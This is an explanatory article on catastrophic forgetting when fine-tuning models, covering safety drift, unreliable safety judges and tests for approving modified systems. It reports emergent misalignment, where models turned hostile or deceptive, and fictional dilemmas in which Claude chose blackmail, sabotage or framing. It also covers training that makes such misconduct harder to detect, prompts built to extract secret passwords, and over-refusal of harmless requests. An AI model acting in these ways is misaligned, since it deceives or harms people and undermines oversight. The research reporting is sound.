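Two models can be equally accurate and still be at very different distances from the base model. Suppose the question is "What is 2 + 2?":

| | "4" | "four" | "5" | Correct | KL from base |
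|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60% | 20% | 20% | 80% | 0 |
| Model R | 74% | 25% | 1% | 99% | 0.43 |
| Model S | 9% | 90% | 1% | 99% | 1.44 |

Model R has mainly stopped giving the wrong answer. Model S has also changed how it writes the right one.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that reinforcement learning tends to produce models like R and supervised fine-tuning can produce models like S. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce answers from an outside source, such as a person or another model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

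Researchers fine-tuned a Qwen 2.5 language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of versions with different settings, using either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, and compared the two methods at equal scores on the new task. Earlier abilities barely changed as the new score rose with reinforcement learning but fell substantially with supervised fine-tuning. In mathematics, even a small gain from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp loss of earlier abilities.

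To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues built a much smaller experiment. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing, then fine-tuned it only to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a right answer for an even image, so the network could solve the task in many ways. They then checked how well each measure of change predicted the loss of accuracy on clothing:

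| Measure of change | Share of variation explained ($R^2$) |
|---|---|
| KL divergence from the base model, on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL divergence with the two models swapped | 0.93 |
| Total variation (another distance between answer distributions) | 0.80 |
| Change in weights, three measures | 0.34–0.58 |
| Change in internal activations, two measures | 0.52–0.55 |

The relationship was the same for both training methods. In the language models it was weaker, with an $R^2$ of 0.71.

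A further test supports the idea that forgetting depends more on how the model ends up behaving than on the training method. In the digit experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate which set of correct answers was closest to the base model. Supervised fine-tuning on those answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

Reinforcement learning stays close to the base model because it can only reinforce answers the model already sometimes gives. If developers sample answers to "2 + 2" from the base model and discard the wrong ones, "4" and "four" keep their original ratio of three to one, almost exactly as in model R. Training on answers from an outside teacher who always writes "four" moves the model towards S.

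KL divergence is convenient because developers can measure it without data from the old tasks. They can have the base model answer questions from the new task, then average the difference between the log probabilities that the base and fine-tuned models assign to those answers. But nobody has explained why a change on the new task should damage unrelated abilities, and Shenfeld and colleagues did not test the link in the largest models.

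### Training on the model's own answers

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, attribute the advantage to on-policy data, which are answers that the model itself generates during training. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models on three tasks: following detailed instructions, answering general-knowledge questions, and combining numbers to reach a target. For each task, they measured the gain in accuracy and the average drop on the other tasks, which also included mathematics problems and two safety tests.

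| Model and new task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
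| Qwen 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

All figures are percentage points, and a negative loss is a small improvement. Supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's answers gave the bigger gain on instructions, so reinforcement learning does not always teach the new task better.

Reinforcement learning often includes an explicit penalty on KL divergence, which could have explained the result. Chen and colleagues removed the penalty, and forgetting stayed about the same except when they trained Llama models on instructions. Models trained with a simpler reinforcement method learned less but also forgot little. They concluded that the source of the training answers mattered most.

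They also found a cheaper method that works almost as well:

1. Let the current model answer every training question several times.
2. Keep the correct answers.
3. Fine-tune the model on them for one pass through the data.
4. Generate new answers with the updated model and repeat.

This method reached about the same accuracy as ordinary supervised fine-tuning, or better, with little or no forgetting. It requires a way to check answers, and it can't start if the model never answers correctly. Repeating the step that generates answers is important. When Chen and colleagues generated them only once, from the base model, forgetting was severe.

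The choice of answers alone does not easily explain that failure, because correct answers can't get closer to the base model than the ones it produces itself. Yet the trained models ended up far from the base model. After training on instructions, the two smallest models had KL divergences of 52 and 25, compared with 2.6 and 1.5 for reinforcement learning. Perhaps repeated training on a fixed set of answers makes those answers much too likely.

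Chen and colleagues also tested KL divergence as a predictor and found a correlation of only 0.52 with forgetting. When they trained the smallest Llama model on general knowledge with answers from the base model, the divergence was 39 and the model lost 34.6 points. With answers from the larger model, the divergence was 48, but the model lost only 28.9 points. The overall correlation is hard to interpret because it combines tasks with typical divergences from below 10 to above 1,000, and each estimate used only 100 examples. Still, exceptions within a single task show that lower divergence doesn't guarantee less forgetting.

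On-policy data don't always prevent forgetting. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, models trained with reinforcement learning also began to forget when the new task was very different from anything they already did.

### Learning a teacher's style

Neither account explains how learning from correct answers can make a model wrong about something it already knew. Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, worked out one way it can happen. They studied a simple model that chooses between two answers and can express each in several ways. Each expression is scored for meaning and for style, and the model outputs the one with the highest total.

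Suppose the right answer to an old question is "no". The score for the meaning is 1.5 for "no" and 1.0 for "yes". On a new task, the teacher is always right but strongly prefers one way of saying yes, and has only a weak preference among ways of saying no. Supervised fine-tuning copies these preferences:

| | Meaning | Style | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite way of saying no | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
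| Favourite way of saying yes | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.8 |

The model now answers yes, although its meaning scores are still higher for no. The style scores depend on the question, so this error is more likely on old questions that resemble the new ones. In Liang and colleagues' model, reinforcement learning avoids the error because it rewards every correct expression equally and so creates no new preference among them.

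In simulations with eight tasks in a row, supervised fine-tuning caused forgetting at every learning rate tested, while reinforcement learning caused none when there was enough data to remove sampling noise. This difference disappeared when the teachers had no stylistic preferences. In a two-task version, the errors provably vanish if supervised training continues long enough in small steps. These results come from a linear model that outputs a single token, so they show that style can cause forgetting but not how much of the forgetting in large language models is due to style.

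All three explanations imply that learning arbitrary details of someone else's answers is risky. They are also partly compatible, since copying a teacher's style is one way to increase KL divergence. Shenfeld and colleagues treat the link between divergence and forgetting as close to a law, but Chen and colleagues found exceptions. A team can use a sudden rise in divergence as an early warning, but it still needs to test the old abilities directly.

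If style is the main cause, reinforcement learning should help most when a task has many correct answers. A model that writes radiology reports can phrase the same finding in hundreds of ways, so its developers have good reason to train it on its own correct reports. A classifier that outputs only "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" has no style to copy, so its developers may gain more from old data.

### Mixing old data into the training

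The most direct protection against forgetting is to keep training on the old task. Developers call this replay or rehearsal, and *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) traces it to work by Robins in 1995. If a share $p$ of the training examples is old, training minimises

$$(1-p)\times\text{average error on new data}+p\times\text{average error on old data}.$$

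A hospital fine-tuning a model on 2,000 new X-rays could add 500 old ones, so that old X-rays make up a fraction $p=0.2$ of the training set. The old X-rays should cover every group the model still has to serve, because replaying only those of adults does little to preserve its accuracy on children.

*Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) measured forgetting in language models fine-tuned on various subjects. Subjects unlike the pretraining data, such as a set of mathematics problems, caused more forgetting than Wikipedia articles did and benefited most from replay, which mixes pretraining data into the fine-tuning data. Replay sometimes improved results on the new subject too, especially in small models, because it reduced overfitting.

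In *Multi-Task Fine-Tuning Enables Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Atomistic Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a chemistry model that predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the forces between them. They fine-tuned it to predict eight other properties of small molecules, then tested it on molecules with ordinary values of each property and on molecules with extreme values. In multi-task fine-tuning, the model continued to train on energies and forces while it learned the new properties, using a separate output layer for each task.

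The table compares each method with a model trained from scratch. Positive figures mean better predictions.

| Method | Ordinary molecules | Extreme molecules |
|---|---|---|
| New output layer only | −37% | +7.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | +17.8% | +5.6% |
| Multi-task fine-tuning | +17.3% | +17.1% |

Ordinary fine-tuning lost most of its advantage on the extreme molecules. For one property, the dipole moment, it was 8.7% worse there than training from scratch.

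The researchers then measured how far the model's internal representations had drifted from those of the base model. They used the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match another set. For one of the properties, the results were:

| | Ordinary molecules | Extreme molecules |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.75 | 6.54 |
| Multi-task fine-tuning | 1.49 | 1.97 |

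The base model's representations clearly separated nitrogen atoms from oxygen atoms, but the two began to overlap after ordinary fine-tuning. Training only the output layer leaves the representations unchanged, but it gave the worst results on ordinary molecules, so the goal isn't to prevent all change.

Multi-task fine-tuning also needed less data. For one property, it used a sixteenth of the labelled examples and performed as well on extreme molecules as ordinary fine-tuning did with the full set.

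The choice of old data mattered. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues normally used energies and forces for organic molecules, which resemble the molecules in the new task. When they replaced these with data on inorganic materials, catalysts or metal-organic frameworks, errors on the extreme molecules rose by 18% to 22%. With the inorganic materials or the frameworks, the model did worse on the extreme molecules than after ordinary fine-tuning. Predictions for ordinary molecules changed little, so a standard test would not have revealed the problem.

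### When the old data are unavailable

Many teams can't use replay directly, because they download a base model without its training data. Hospitals may also have to delete old records to protect patients' privacy. Storing the features of old cases instead of the cases themselves takes less space, but *Prior-Free Continual Learning with Unlabeled Data in the Wild* (2023) notes that these features may no longer suit the model once it has learned something new.

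When the original training data is unavailable, a language model can generate a substitute. In the simplest version, described in *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting* (2025), the base model writes text without a prompt, and developers train on this text together with the new examples. This requires no knowledge of the original data, but generation can be slow because the model writes one token at a time.

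If developers still have some idea of the earlier tasks, they can create more relevant examples. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal* (2024) generates questions and answers similar to the earlier training data, sorts them into clusters, and keeps typical examples from each cluster so that no topic dominates.

Synthetic examples can preserve the base model's mistakes along with its abilities, and they may reveal private details from the original data. They also tend to miss rare cases, because a model seldom generates things that were rare in its training data. For image models, developers can instead collect unlabelled images from other sources. The 2023 paper on unlabelled data selects the images on which the old and new models' raw scores differ most, which focuses the effort on cases where the model's behaviour has changed.

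Even with these substitutes, a team still needs some real test cases from the old environment. A hospital that had to delete its old X-rays could ask its radiologists to label a few hundred current ones, which would be too few to train on but enough to reveal a 10-point loss. A team that adapts a chatbot should also test safety behaviour separately, because it can disappear even when accuracy holds steady.

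## Checking that safety behaviour survived

Language models learn to decline harmful requests much as they learn everything else. After pretraining, developers show a model examples of good refusals or reward it for refusing. Later fine-tuning on tax questions or radiology reports can weaken this behaviour, just as it can weaken other abilities.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that fine-tuning a chat model on even common, harmless datasets could weaken its safety training, though less than harmful data did. Researchers have since confirmed this in many models, but the size of the effect varies widely. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, fine-tuned four models on up to five kinds of harmless data and averaged their refusal rates over seven sets of harmful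 requests. Refusal rates fell in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and data. The drop was at most 5.6 percentage points after training on mathematics, 26 to 44 points after training on general instructions, and 0.3 to 64.5 points after training on code, depending on the model. They ran each combination only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

Fine-tuning can change other behaviour too, sometimes for the better. In *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026), fine-tuning on programming increased a measure of stereotyping, and fine-tuning on medical questions lowered truthfulness scores. In another of its experiments, fine-tuning improved the behaviour the researchers were monitoring.

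A general safety test can miss the damage that matters most to a particular user. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. But on a test of fair lending, the share of its answers that justified a decision by sex, religion or another protected attribute rose from 67% to 96%. Its loan decisions had improved, so the new version would have scored better on an ordinary test.

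### Medical models in control of a robot

Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, tested whether medical fine-tuning makes a model safer around patients, using 72 language models in a simulated patient room. Each model received a list of 11 robot skills and, one at a time, 270 harmful instructions, such as an order to ignore an emergency alarm. It could refuse or write a plan of action. Another language model, GPT-5.4, judged whether each response violated the American Medical Association's ethical principles.

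On average, the models violated at least one principle in 54.4% of cases. To isolate the effect of specialisation, the researchers compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts. The medical models' violation rate was 3.4 percentage points lower on average, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.451). Seven of the 14 were safer than their counterparts, including the UltraMedical models and the 27-billion-weight version of MedGemma. Meditron3, OpenBioLLM, the Aloe models and the 4-billion-weight version of MedGemma were less safe than theirs.

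With only 14 pairs, the test could easily have missed a modest average effect. But the variation matters more to a hospital than the average, because the hospital will use one model and can't take "medical" in its name as evidence that it is safer.

Nakao and Takemoto also rewrote each harmful instruction as a harmless one, to check that the safer models were not refusing everything. They then tried adding a reminder to behave responsibly to the prompts of the 17 least safe models. The reminder lowered the average violation rate only from 90.1% to 84.6%, and it made the smaller MedGemma refuse 96.3% of harmless instructions, up from 7.0%.

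### Incoherent answers and unreliable judges

Reading thousands of answers takes a long time, so researchers usually use an automated judge, a model that labels each answer as safe or unsafe. Fine-tuning can make these labels unreliable.

Researchers at Canada's National Research Council fine-tuned four models on five harmless datasets, using four LoRA settings for each (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*). They then tested the fine-tuned models on 1,840 harmful requests from several benchmarks. The table shows the share of answers that one judge, Llama Guard, labelled unsafe. It gives the most accurate version for each task.

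| Fine-tuning task | Qwen 4B | Qwen 8B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 27.0% | 6.8% | 5.1% |
| Mathematics, with written solutions | 8.5% | 7.0% | 6.9% |
| Science, with written reasoning | 14.2% | 5.7% | 3.6% |
| Science, answered with one letter | 48.7% | 35.8% | 6.5% |
| Reading, answered true or false | 5.2% | 7.1% | 7.8% |

Vishnubhotla and colleagues read some of the answers from Qwen models trained on one-letter answers and found that the models had overfitted to the format, often replying to harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe, which helped make the models appear far more dangerous after training. A model that replies this way has lost the ability to hold a conversation, which is a serious fault but not the same as becoming more dangerous.

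The choice of benchmark can also reverse the conclusion. After training on mathematics, Llama 8B was safer than the original on one set of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench, and less safe on another, a selection from BeaverTails. The judge's definition of safety matters too. A judge that looks for refusals counts any helpful reply as a failure, even one that explains the dangers and gives no usable instructions. As training continued, one judge found fewer harmful answers from the smallest Llama model, while another found that it complied with more requests.

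All of these tests were in English. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) fine-tuned Tiny Aya, a model with 3.35 billion weights, on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese. An automated judge flagged 5.2% of the model's Korean answers to harmful requests before fine-tuning and 17.9% afterwards, while the share flagged in English barely changed. The Korean share rose by about the same amount when they left Korean out of the training data. A company that tests only in English, or only in the languages it trained on, could miss a change like this.

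Part of the rise came from how the automated judge scored answers. In one training run, it measured an increase of 14.1 points, while three native Korean speakers, who did not know which version had written each answer, found increases of 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 points. One of the researchers had also read Korean answers and detected no clear change. The judge also flagged answers to harmless Korean requests 5.5 points more often after fine-tuning. The safety loss in Korean was therefore probably real but smaller than the judge's scores indicated.

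### A test procedure

These results suggest the following procedure for a team that adapts a language model:

1. Collect harmful requests from at least two benchmarks, and write others that fit the intended use, such as a request to reject a borrower because of religion. Add harmless requests that look harmful, for example "How do I kill a Python process?" Include every language the model will serve.
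2. Run the original and fine-tuned models on the same requests with the same settings.
3. Separate out incoherent answers before judging safety. A sudden rise in perplexity can help to find them, but someone should read a sample. If the new task requires one-letter answers, rewrite some harmful requests as multiple-choice questions, so that the test fits how the model will work.
4. Score the coherent answers with two judges, one that looks for refusals and one that looks for harm. Run both on the harmless requests too, to see whether their labels react to a change in style.
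5. Mix up the answers from both models and have people who speak each language read a sample without knowing which model wrote them. Oversample the requests on which a judge's verdict changed, and weight the results accordingly.
6. Report the rates of harmful, refused and incoherent answers separately, along with the rate of refusals on harmless requests.

Suppose a fine-tuned model gives harmful answers to 60 of 1,000 harmful requests and replies to another 400 with a single letter. If the judge correctly flags the 60 as harmful but also flags 150 of the single-letter replies, the reported rate of harmful answers is 21%. After step 3, the results show 6% harmful and 40% incoherent replies, so the team knows what to repair.

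### Why refusals are fragile

Refusals can collapse while most other abilities survive, so ordinary forgetting seems an incomplete explanation. One proposal is that refusing depends on a few sensitive directions in the weights. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, measured this with the Fisher matrix:

$$F=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}g_i\,g_i^\top$$

Here $g_i$ measures how strongly each weight affects the log probability of the right answer to request $i$. The eigenvalues of $F$ measure how sensitive the answers are to weight changes in different directions. The largest eigenvalues made up 49% of the sum of the 64 largest in each part of the model for refusals, and 27% for science questions. After a little harmless fine-tuning, sensitivity in the final layer rose about elevenfold for refusals, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions.

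Guo and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned model still represents a request as harmful, but this no longer leads it to refuse. The signal for refusing still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for complying became larger. A few safety examples restored refusals, which suggests that fine-tuning had not erased everything the model had learned about harm.

In 2024, Qi and other colleagues proposed a related idea, that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer. A model that begins with an apology will usually go on to refuse. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, making answers start like a refusal could halve the rate of harmful ones without changing the weights. This fits both ideas, because the final layers of the model determine those first words.

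Some researchers attribute the loss of safety behaviour to particular training examples that change the weights in ways that conflict with safety. Guo and colleagues found that randomly chosen examples and those with the least conflict did comparable damage, so filtering out suspicious examples may not be enough to prevent the loss.

Forgetting may still contribute to the loss of safety. Nikkumbh and colleagues found that random changes to the weights, as large as those from fine-tuning, did not detectably raise the rate of flagged Korean answers, so the direction of the change matters. Training the model to summarise news did raise the rate, even though its summaries improved. But the model's score on general tasks also fell in that experiment, so they could not separate the loss of safety from wider damage.

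If safety had its own directions in the weights, developers could protect them and let fine-tuning change the rest. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this on five open models. Let $\Delta$ be the change that fine-tuning makes to the weights, and let $P$ select the directions in which safety training had changed them most. The researchers removed that part of the update:

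$$\Delta'=\Delta-P\Delta$$

They applied this to models trained on mathematics problems mixed with some harmful material. As they removed more of the update, harmful answers became less common, but mathematics scores fell too. Removing the supposed safety directions lowered mathematics scores more than removing random directions did, and it reduced harmful answers at about the same rate.

This is compatible with Guo and colleagues' result. Refusals may depend on only a few directions, but those directions may also matter for other abilities. In that case, methods that protect or restore the directions will often weaken those other abilities.

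### Narrow training that changes conduct broadly

In a 2025 paper, Betley and colleagues described fine-tuning chat models to write code with security flaws without warning the user. Some of the models then gave hostile or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment. This did not happen when the training requests gave a legitimate reason for the flaws, such as a computer security class.

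Other researchers have since reproduced the effect with different models and other kinds of bad advice. How often it appears varies widely, and its cause is still debated. These experiments used harmful training data, whereas a model can lose its refusals after training on ordinary examples. But a company's records can contain dishonest or careless answers. A team that trains on such records should remove any such answers it can find, then ask the fine-tuned model open-ended questions outside its task.

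### Good conduct that does not carry over

The reverse problem is that a model may learn to behave well only in situations like those in its safety training. Researchers at Anthropic studied this using fictional dilemmas in which a model could pursue its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of examples and measured how often it misbehaved:

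| Training examples | Amount (million tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour | 30 | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour and ethical reasons | 30 | 3% |
| The same kind of examples, in a larger set | 85 | 1% |
| Advice to a user who faces a dilemma | 3 | about 1% |

The advice examples were the least like the test, since the user rather than the model had to decide what to do. Yet training on them worked as well as 28 times as much training on dilemmas like those in the test, and the resulting model also did best on a separate, broader audit. The quality of the advice was crucial. Without the step in which Claude revised each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

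Training directly on test-like dilemmas improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes misconduct harder to detect without making it much rarer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received this training, almost never used blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

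What a model learned earlier can also affect how safety training generalises. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents that described different principles, then gave both the same safety fine-tuning. The models could still end up with different values. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. So although advice examples are promising, models trained on them still need to be tested in unfamiliar situations.

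A team that adds refusals to its fine-tuning data should keep at least one safety benchmark out of training. Otherwise, a good score may show only that the model has learned to refuse the kinds of requests it was trained on.

### Repairing the fine-tuned model

If the tests show a loss, the team can retrain with safety examples or try to repair the finished model. One repair method from late 2026 is SPECTRA, which Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*. It works in three steps:

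1. Run the original model on harmful and harmless requests, and subtract its average internal activations on the harmless ones from those on the harmful ones. The difference is a "refusal direction", $r$.
2. In the fine-tuned model, find the part of a layer's output that is most active on harmful requests. The matrix $\Pi$ selects this part.
3. Edit the layer's weights so that its output $h$ becomes

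$$h'=h+\alpha\,(r^\top\Pi h)\,r.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the repair. The bracketed term should be large for a harmful request and close to zero for a harmless one, so the repair should hardly change ordinary answers.

Chhabra and colleagues tested the method on five specialised versions of two older models, Llama 2 and Gemma 2. The first two columns of results show how often harmful requests succeeded before and after the repair. The last two show changes in percentage points.

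| Model | Harmful requests in its field | With an automated attack | Refusals of harmless requests | Average of five general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medicine | 28.8% → 11.6% | 31% → 6% | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| Llama 2, law | 17.0% → 6.5% | 66% → 43% | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Llama 2, finance | 8.5% → 7.1% | 62% → 47% | +0.1 | +1.1 |
| Gemma 2, medicine | 20.0% → 5.4% | 36% → 0% | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| Gemma 2, finance | 71.8% → 7.0% | 66% → 1% | +1.3 | −2.0 |

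The finance version of Gemma 2 gained the most safety and lost the most general ability, including 5 points on a reading test. We would expect this if refusals and other abilities share directions in the weights. The harmless requests were ordinary instructions that didn't look dangerous, so the test may understate how often the repaired models refuse unnecessarily. The method also requires the original model, and Chhabra and colleagues had to adjust the method's settings for each version.

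A simpler method is to mix some of the original model's refusals into the fine-tuning data. Nikkumbh and colleagues did this with five copies of 47 refusals. In the two runs they compared, 6.2% of Korean answers were flagged, close to the original model's 5.2%, instead of 15.5% and 18.9%. But the model refused about 15% of harmless English requests that looked harmful, compared with 9.6% for the original and 6% after ordinary fine-tuning. Nobody read the repaired model's answers, and the judge may have favoured explicit refusals.

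A safety repair that is too strong can do more harm than the fine-tuning did. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a clinical assistant, and its refusal rate on one set of harmful requests fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. A carefully tuned repair raised the rate to 72.0% and kept the assistant's score on medical questions at about 53%. In a separate run, a different repair at full strength reduced the refusal rate to 13.5% and the medical score to 20.7%. A team should therefore try several strengths and rerun the safety and new-task tests after each one.

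## Approving the modified system

Once a team has modified a model and checked what it lost, someone has to decide whether to put the new version into use. The team should write down its requirement before it sees the results, then test the model on enough new cases to show whether it meets that requirement. Cases the team used to choose a learning rate or a mix of old and new weights don't count as new. In some fields, the law may treat the modified system as a new one that needs its own assessment.

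### How many cases are enough

If a model is right on a share $\hat a$ of $n$ randomly drawn cases, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat a(1-\hat a)}{n}}.$$

With 400 cases and 90% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is $1.96\times0.015$, or about 3 percentage points, so the true accuracy is probably between 87% and 93%. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

If the hospital requires 90% accuracy, a score of exactly 90% is weak evidence that a model meets the requirement, since a model just below it would score that high about half the time. To keep the risk of approving such a model below 5%, the hospital has to set the pass mark at 371 right answers out of 400, or nearly 93%. But a model with a true accuracy of 92% would then pass only about a third of the time. With 1,600 cases and the same 5% risk, it would pass about 86% of the time. A team with few labelled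 cases therefore needs a model well above the requirement to have a good chance of approval.

Even a test without failures shows only that the failure rate is probably below some limit. If a model failed on 1% of cases, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 would be $0.99^{300}\approx4.9\%$, so after 300 cases without a failure, the rate is probably below 1%. A single failure among the 300 would raise that limit to about 1.6%. In general, the limit after $n$ cases without a failure is about $3/n$, so showing that a model fails less than once in 10,000 cases takes about 30,000 cases without a failure.

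These formulas assume that the cases are independent, with only one X-ray per patient, and that they come from the conditions in which people will use the model.

### Separate samples for important groups

Suppose 10% of a hospital's patients are children, and the model is 92.2% accurate on adults and 70% on children. Its overall accuracy is 90%. A random sample of 400 patients would include only about 40 children, which is too few to measure the model's accuracy on children well. Even at 90% accuracy, the margin of error for 40 children is about 9 points either way.

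The hospital could instead test 400 adults and 400 children. It can still calculate the overall accuracy by weighting each group by its real share of patients, which gives $0.9\times92.2\%+0.1\times70\%\approx90\%$.

Rare diseases cause the same problem. At a clinic where 2% of patients have pneumonia, a random sample of 400 patients contains about eight cases, too few to reliably estimate what share of cases the model misses. The clinic should collect a separate sample of patients with pneumonia to measure sensitivity.

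Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If a team compares 20 groups with a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The team should choose the important groups in advance. If a group does badly, the team should retest it on new cases rather than dismiss the result as chance.

### Comparing versions case by case

Two updates can have the same accuracy as the old version but change its behaviour by very different amounts. Here are two invented updates to a model that was right on 360 of 400 cases:

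| | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|
| Right before and after | 358 | 330 |
| Wrong before, right after | 2 | 30 |
| Right before, wrong after | 2 | 30 |
| Wrong before and after | 38 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |

After update B, the model gets one in twelve of the cases it used to get right wrong. These failures, called behavioural regressions, matter especially when staff have learned from experience which of the model's answers they can trust.

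Testing both versions on the same cases also makes the comparison more precise. If an update fixes $c$ cases and breaks $b$, the change in accuracy is $(c-b)/n$, with a standard error of

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(c-b)^2}{n}}.$$

Suppose an update fixes 18 of 400 cases and breaks 6, raising accuracy from 90% to 93%. The standard error of the gain is 1.2 points, so the true gain is probably between 0.6 and 5.4 points. If the team had tested each version on a different set of 400 cases, the interval would have been −0.9 to 6.9 points, which wouldn't have ruled out a loss.

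Someone should then read the six broken cases. Six false alarms in healthy adults may be acceptable in exchange for 18 corrections, but six missed pneumonias in children probably aren't.

Language models can answer the same case differently from one run to the next, so some apparent regressions will be due to chance. Running the old version twice on the same cases shows how many differences to expect without any modification.

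### Forecasting rare failures

Some failures are too rare to appear in a test. If one request in a hundred million is likely to make a chatbot give a harmful answer, a test of a million requests will probably include none of these, but ten billion requests after deployment will include about a hundred.

In 2025, Jones and colleagues proposed forecasting such failures from near misses. The method, which Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, examine and extend, works as follows:

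1. For each of $M$ test requests, calculate the probability $p$ that the model gives a harmful answer. This is possible even if it never gives one during the test.
2. Convert each probability into a risk score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$, which spreads out the values near 0 and 1.
3. Take the highest scores, usually the top ten. Estimate that a share $i/(M+1)$ of all requests would score above the $i$-th highest.
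4. Fit a straight line that relates the logarithm of this share to the score.
5. Extend the line to the number of requests expected in use.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, the fitted line rises by 0.5 each time requests become ten times rarer:

| Share of requests with a higher score | Risk score | Probability of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −1.5 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.0 | 7% |
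| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | −0.5 | 19% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 0 | 37% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 (forecast) | 0.5 | 55% |

The worst request in the test would probably not have produced a harmful answer, but the worst of a million requests is forecast to produce one more often than not.

The forecast relies on the line staying straight far beyond the test data and on the test including the kinds of request that cause the worst failures. Schwarzer and Niekum separated the errors by cause. Chance variation in the top scores usually makes the forecast slightly too high. If the true relationship curves, the forecast can be too high or too low. If the test omits a dangerous kind of request, the forecast is too low, which is the most worrying error for someone approving a system.

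They demonstrated this last error with a game in which a language model had to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were strings optimised to extract the password. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of these strings, so the forecast could describe only the ordinary prompts. A simulated period of use with 891 prompts usually contained at least one.

Forecasting also failed on prompts from real users. Schwarzer and Niekum took chatbot prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion weights.

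In those experiments, the test prompts and the prompts in use came from the same source. In another version of the password game, the test contained only the mildest family of prompts, and the prompts in use came from the other families. The average squared error in the log probability rose from 3.08 to 13.83, so the typical error roughly doubled.

Measuring the shift beforehand may not help. Schwarzer and Niekum proved that two sets of scores can be almost identical by common measures, including KL divergence, and still differ by any amount in their rarest values. An accurate description of the new environment based on its typical inputs can therefore miss the most important difference.

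They addressed this by modifying the model again so that the forecast becomes accurate. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small simulated test and a large simulated period of use, then adjusted the weights to reduce the forecast's error. In the password game, this cut the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and made the model far less likely to reveal the password. On the toxic prompts, their first attempts ruined the model's ordinary replies, but a gentler version left them intact and cut the error by a factor of about 3.

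In the password game, the remedy still worked when test conditions differed from actual use, but it needed samples of the prompts in use, which a team rarely has for a truly new environment. The trained models also had at most 8 billion weights. For now, a high forecast is a good reason to withhold approval, but a low one isn't enough to grant it. Teams should also search for dangerous kinds of input and test each kind separately.

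### Outside hospitals or the hospital itself

Medical researchers disagree about where the test cases should come from. The traditional standard is external validation, which means testing a finished model on patients from hospitals that supplied none of its training data.

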